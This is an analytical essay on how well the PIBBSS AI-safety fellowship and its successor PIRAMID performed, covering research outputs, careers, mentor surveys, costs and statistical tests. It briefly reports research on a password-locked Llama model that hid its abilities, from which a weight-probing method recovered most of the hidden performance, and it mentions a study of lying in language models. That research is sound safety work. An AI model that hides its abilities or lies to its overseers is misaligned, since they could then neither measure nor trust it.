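PIRAMID, the PrincInt division that several former affiliates help to lead, borrows its approach from statistical physics. Physicists often describe systems with huge numbers of parts using a few quantities that matter at a given scale, and PIRAMID hopes to describe networks the same way.

The division has three teams. Dmitry Vaintrob's team works on theories of how networks learn, and Andrew Mack's builds tools for reading and steering them. Ari Brill's creates artificial datasets with known hidden structure, so that the other two teams can check their work. The arrangement is much like Shai's experiment, and it builds Teixeira's preference for feedback into how the division runs.

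PIRAMID trained a network on data modeled on percolation, the physics of how connected clusters form, and found that the hidden variables were easier to read from the network's activity than from the raw data. Mack's team searches for small changes to a model's weights that strongly affect its behavior. In a version of Llama 3 70B that hid its abilities unless given a password, the method recovered 85% of the hidden performance using fewer than 64 prompts. This method is closer to a practical safety tool than anything in the original belief-state paper.

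PIRAMID is part of PIAMI (Physics-Informed Ambitious Mechanistic Interpretability), a wider program that also runs workshops and supports new academic groups. Teixeira introduced it in the keynote at the April 2026 workshop. One argument for it is that physicists have long developed theories and measuring instruments together.

The workshop brought together physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers, and the vocabulary problem of 2022 recurred. According to PrincInt, some talks were all physics and others all interpretability, and many of the academics didn't know important safety research from outside universities. The organizer planned to hold fewer talks next time and to give speakers a prompt to help them put their work in context.

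Like the original PIBBSS, PIRAMID recruits outside scientists and takes their theories seriously. But it drops most of the original fields, including law, ecology and political economy, and concentrates on the single problem of understanding the inside of a neural network. Kidd was right that PIBBSS would move toward interpretability, although statistical physics is not the mainstream approach to it. Weil and most of the 2022 agent foundations fellows would have no obvious place in PIRAMID and would still have to apply to the fellowship.

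## How the outcomes were evaluated

Adam Shai's and Gabriel Weil's projects are two successes out of dozens of attempts, so they show little about how a typical fellow did. The main evidence on that comes from the reports PIBBSS published after each of the first three summers. In the latest of these, PIBBSS credited the fellowship with producing research, changing careers, helping mentors and building ties between AI safety and other fields.

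PIBBSS does not appear to have published a similar report on the 2025 or 2026 cohorts, so no published survey covers a cohort that Teixeira helped to lead from the start.

### Research output

PIBBSS relied mostly on its own judgment and that of its mentors. Better evidence would be outside experts judging the work, or other researchers building on it. After 2022, PIBBSS estimated that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made "interesting progress on promising research programs", but conceded that too little of it had been turned into something others could read. When a reader asked why the report didn't link to the projects, PIBBSS answered that some teams had published or submitted their work. It said others were still working, were checking whether their ideas were safe to release, or had mainly informed their mentor's research.

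Some projects did need time. According to the PIBBSS funding memo, one project on how a learning system can motivate itself began in the 2022 fellowship and reached CogSci, a cognitive science conference, in 2024. But PIBBSS never named the 6 to 10 fellows, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

Ammann and Nešić were "considerably more excited" about the 2023 research, and listed every project, including one with no written work. Seven months later, Ammann wrote the comment about not being entirely happy with the concrete output of the first two years. Both statements can be true if 2023 was better than 2022 but still fell short, though someone who read only the first report would have had a more favorable impression.

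In 2024, 6 of the 8 mentors who answered rated the outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher. One described some of the interpretability work as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", which is a good result for a newcomer. That comment is more informative than most of the praise PIBBSS quotes.

The organizer of Dovetail, a comparable fellowship that had not yet produced a paper, wrote in *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that PIBBSS projects sometimes led to papers, mostly when they centered on experiments.

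### Careers

To show that it changed a fellow's career, PIBBSS would need to know where the fellow was working a year or two later and have some idea of where they would have been otherwise. In 2022 it judged that 11 to 15 fellows had gained significant exposure to AI risk and that the program had made a significant difference to 12. Its main reason was that many of them had known little about the subject. But all 20 had applied to an alignment program, so some might have found another way into the field.

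Ammann and Nešić thought the 2023 program did better, and were surprised by how committed fellows remained. They reported that some went on to teach university courses on AI safety or to join organizations such as Apart, but didn't say how many. At least one 2023 fellow, Eleni Angelou, was still in the field in winter 2026, with a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to PrincInt's home page.

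The same page advertises 73 alumni "placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities". Judging by the cohort sizes, this is probably everyone who had finished the fellowship rather than a count of successes. Many fellows came from universities, so someone who went straight back to their old department would presumably count as placed.

### Mentors and ties between fields

Experienced mentors are scarce, so it matters whether they could have spent the summer better. When PIBBSS asked them this in 2022, ten of the 14 mentors answered. Six said the fellowship was a better use of their time than the alternative, and two said it was equally good. For 2023 the organizers published only quotations. In 2024 "the majority" found mentoring more useful than their typical work, and 8 of 9 were somewhat or pretty likely to want to mentor again. Six out of ten is also a majority, so these results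 don't show whether mentors were more satisfied in 2024 than in 2022.

The best evidence of ties between fields would be people who keep working together after the funding ends. PIBBSS counted three to five long-term collaborations among the 2022 fellows and mentors. It also reported that one fellow was organizing a workshop on AI risk at ALife 2023, a conference on artificial life. The workshop took place, with PIBBSS as a co-organizer, and is one of the few plans in these reports that can be traced from one year to the next. The roughly 170 visitors to the 2023 symposium are weaker evidence, because the organizers didn't report how many came from outside AI safety. The postdocs that PIBBSS advertised with the Fields Institute for 2026 are probably stronger evidence, since an established mathematics institute shares the work of hosting them.

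### What became of the 2024 projects

Matthew Clarke came from biomedical research and studied sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features in the hope that each corresponds to a recognizable concept. Researchers often treat these features as independent. Clarke found that some combinations occur far more often than others, so someone who inspects features one at a time may miss what a group of them represents. The Alignment Forum's *PIBBSS* page lists the resulting post, *Compositionality and Ambiguity*.

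Magdalena Wache worked on the mathematics of cause and effect at different levels of detail. Scientists usually draw causal relationships as a graph and read from it which variables are independent. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) showed in *Factored space models* where this method fails. Suppose $X$ is a list of measurements, $Y$ is their average, and $Z$ is $Y$ plus random noise. Anyone who knows $Y$ learns nothing more about $Z$ from $X$, and the same is true with $X$ and $Y$ swapped, because $Y$ can be calculated from $X$. But $Z$ depends on the two together, and no graph can represent all of this, because under the usual rules the first two facts would make $Z$ independent of both.

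Their alternative describes every possible outcome by a set of independent coordinates, $\Omega = \Omega_1 \times \dots \times \Omega_k$. A variable's "history" is the set of coordinates it depends on. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap. The team proved that this happens exactly when the variables are statistically independent under every probability distribution that keeps the coordinates independent. The rule also covers averages and other quantities calculated from the original variables.

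PIBBSS praised Wache for getting the work polished so quickly. But the framework builds on earlier work by Scott Garrabrant, and four of the six authors listed MIRI as an affiliation, so the fellowship may have done more to speed up the paper than to make it possible. The paper has had at least a few readers elsewhere, since Dovetail's fellows studied it together.

Aron Vallinder examined whether language models can develop indirect reciprocity, in which individuals help those with a reputation for helping others. The work appeared as *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), and AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, accepted it as an extended abstract. Vallinder thanked both PIBBSS and Longview Philanthropy for funding, so PIBBSS can claim only part of the credit. PIBBSS also described the project as a continuation of his existing work, so it counts as a research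 result more than a career change.

Yevgeny Liokumovich worked on singular learning theory, which asks how complex a model really is. Statisticians can compare models by their free energy, a score that combines how badly a model fits the data with a penalty for complexity. For an ordinary model with $d$ parameters and $n$ data points, the penalty is about $\frac{d}{2}\log n$. In a neural network, many different parameter settings can produce the same behavior, so counting parameters exaggerates its complexity. A theorem by Sumio Watanabe corrects for this:

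$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1)$$

Here $L_n(w_0)$ measures the error of the best parameters. The number $\lambda$ is smaller than $d/2$ when whole curves or surfaces of parameters fit equally well, and $m$ is a whole number that depends on the same geometry. The last term is the remainder, which stays bounded as the data grow. Liokumovich tried to work out what it contains.

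PIBBSS linked to a recorded talk on this project but no paper. Research on the subject is active. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects the theory to how far a model can be compressed. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory, which describes idealized Bayesian learning, also predicts what ordinary training finds. Guillaume Corlouer had tested that on very small models in the 2023 fellowship, with mixed results. PIBBSS evidently picked a question that mathematicians still care about, but only later work that used Liokumovich's result would show that he had made progress on it.

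Among the 2024 fellows, Agustín Martinez Suñé made the clearest career change. He combined automated planning with language models to get measurable safety guarantees. PIBBSS reported in 2024 that the fellowship had led directly to a postdoc offer. By February 2026 he was a postdoc at Oxford, and he says the program played a key role in the move. PrincInt's home page lists the jobs of six alumni, and he is the only 2024 fellow among them. Wache gave MIRI and PIBBSS as her affiliations in December 2024, and Liokumovich was already a professor at Toronto when he arrived.

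### Who did the judging

The surveys only include opinions from people who ran the fellowship or took part in it. Mentors also have the final say in choosing fellows, so each mentor was rating someone they had picked. Only eight mentors answered, so one different answer would change the result by 12.5 percentage points. The figures can't show a trend because PIBBSS changed its questions each year.

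PIBBSS kept fuller evaluations than those it published. It offered to discuss a more detailed report on 2022 with evaluators, based its public account of 2023 on an internal report, and made the full 2024 report available to funders. These evaluations would be more reassuring if funders could check them. Explaining his $25,000 grant, Kidd wrote that he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts. He thought PIBBSS was well placed to provide that expertise.

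### Using rejected applicants as a comparison

PIBBSS could run a better test with names it already has. In 2022 it interviewed about 40 people, and 20 became fellows. The other 20 or so had also wanted to work on alignment and had passed the same early stages. PIBBSS could check a few years later how many people in each group work on AI safety. If the program made the difference for 12 fellows, the number should be much higher among the fellows.

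The comparison could overstate PIBBSS's effect, because the selectors were trying to pick the most promising people, who might have done better anyway. It could also understate the effect, because the 20 fellows are those who accepted offers, and some of the others may have turned the program down for something better. Rejected applicants may also have joined MATS or a similar program, which would shrink the gap between the groups. That is appropriate if the question is whether they needed PIBBSS in particular, but it would hide the value of having such programs at all.

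Twenty people per group is also very few. If 12 fellows and 8 of the others were working in the field, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. Chance would become an unlikely explanation only with a gap of something like 15 to 7. PIBBSS could pool several years and compare only applicants whom the selectors had rated about equally. Choosing randomly among the last few candidates would be better still.

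### What the results cost

The memo's estimates of $30,000 for an extra fellow and $50,000 for an affiliate come to $10,000 and about $8,300 a month, respectively. At $30,000 each, 20 fellows cost $600,000. If the program made a real difference to 12 of them, as PIBBSS believed in 2022, each changed career cost $50,000, or $150,000 if the true number was four.

These sums leave out most of the organization's costs. In its cheapest plan, PIBBSS asked for $1.2 million to run for 12 months with 10 fellows, who would account for only $300,000 at the marginal rate of $30,000 each. The main request was $3 million for 18 months and 20 fellows, and the largest was $5.1 million for two years with 20 fellows each year. Much of the money beyond the fellows' marginal cost would pay for technical staff and other programs. The marginal rate helps a donor decide whether to fund one more fellow, but it makes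 the whole operation look much cheaper than it is.

Affiliates are harder to assess, since PIBBSS doesn't seem to have published a survey of them. Besides the belief-state paper, the memo lists a study of lying in language models that Dombrowski and Corlouer began and finished during the first affiliate cohort. A workshop at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it.

### Betting on a few large successes

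Even if all of this is true, the money could still have been well spent, because one exceptional researcher might be worth more than all the others put together. PIBBSS suspected this after 2022, on what it called light evidence. In a comment on the memo, Gavin Leech, who disclosed having volunteered on the PIBBSS admissions team, described the strategy as "hits-based" and wrote that impressive newcomers to AI safety quite often turned out to have come through PIBBSS. In 2023, Abram Demski gave Martín Soto a 20% chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in alignment.

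This is a reasonable way to fund basic research, but if only the best one or two fellows matter, the surveys are nearly irrelevant, even though most mentors gave a 7 or more. Any group of 73 researchers also has a best member, so anyone who looks for successes afterwards will find some.

PIBBSS could make the claim testable by defining a large success in advance, perhaps as a research direction that people with no connection to PIBBSS are still pursuing three years later. It would also have to commit to an expected success rate. If one fellow in 20 were a large success, the chance of seeing none among 73 would be about 2%, so seeing none would be strong evidence against the claim. If the rate were one in 50, that chance would be about 23%, and PIBBSS would need roughly 150 fellows before seeing none became strong evidence. At that rate, each success would cost about $1.5 million in marginal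 fellowship spending alone. PIBBSS could also ask every mentor for a forecast like Demski's and check later whether the fellows they rated highest did best.

The evaluation also depends on which program the successes came from. Weil credits the fellowship with his start in AI safety, so his paper is evidence for the fellowship. Shai, however, was an affiliate. If the largest successes come mostly from people like Shai, they are evidence for the affiliate program instead. According to PrincInt's *Affiliate Program* page, the organization was not actively enrolling new affiliates in March 2026.
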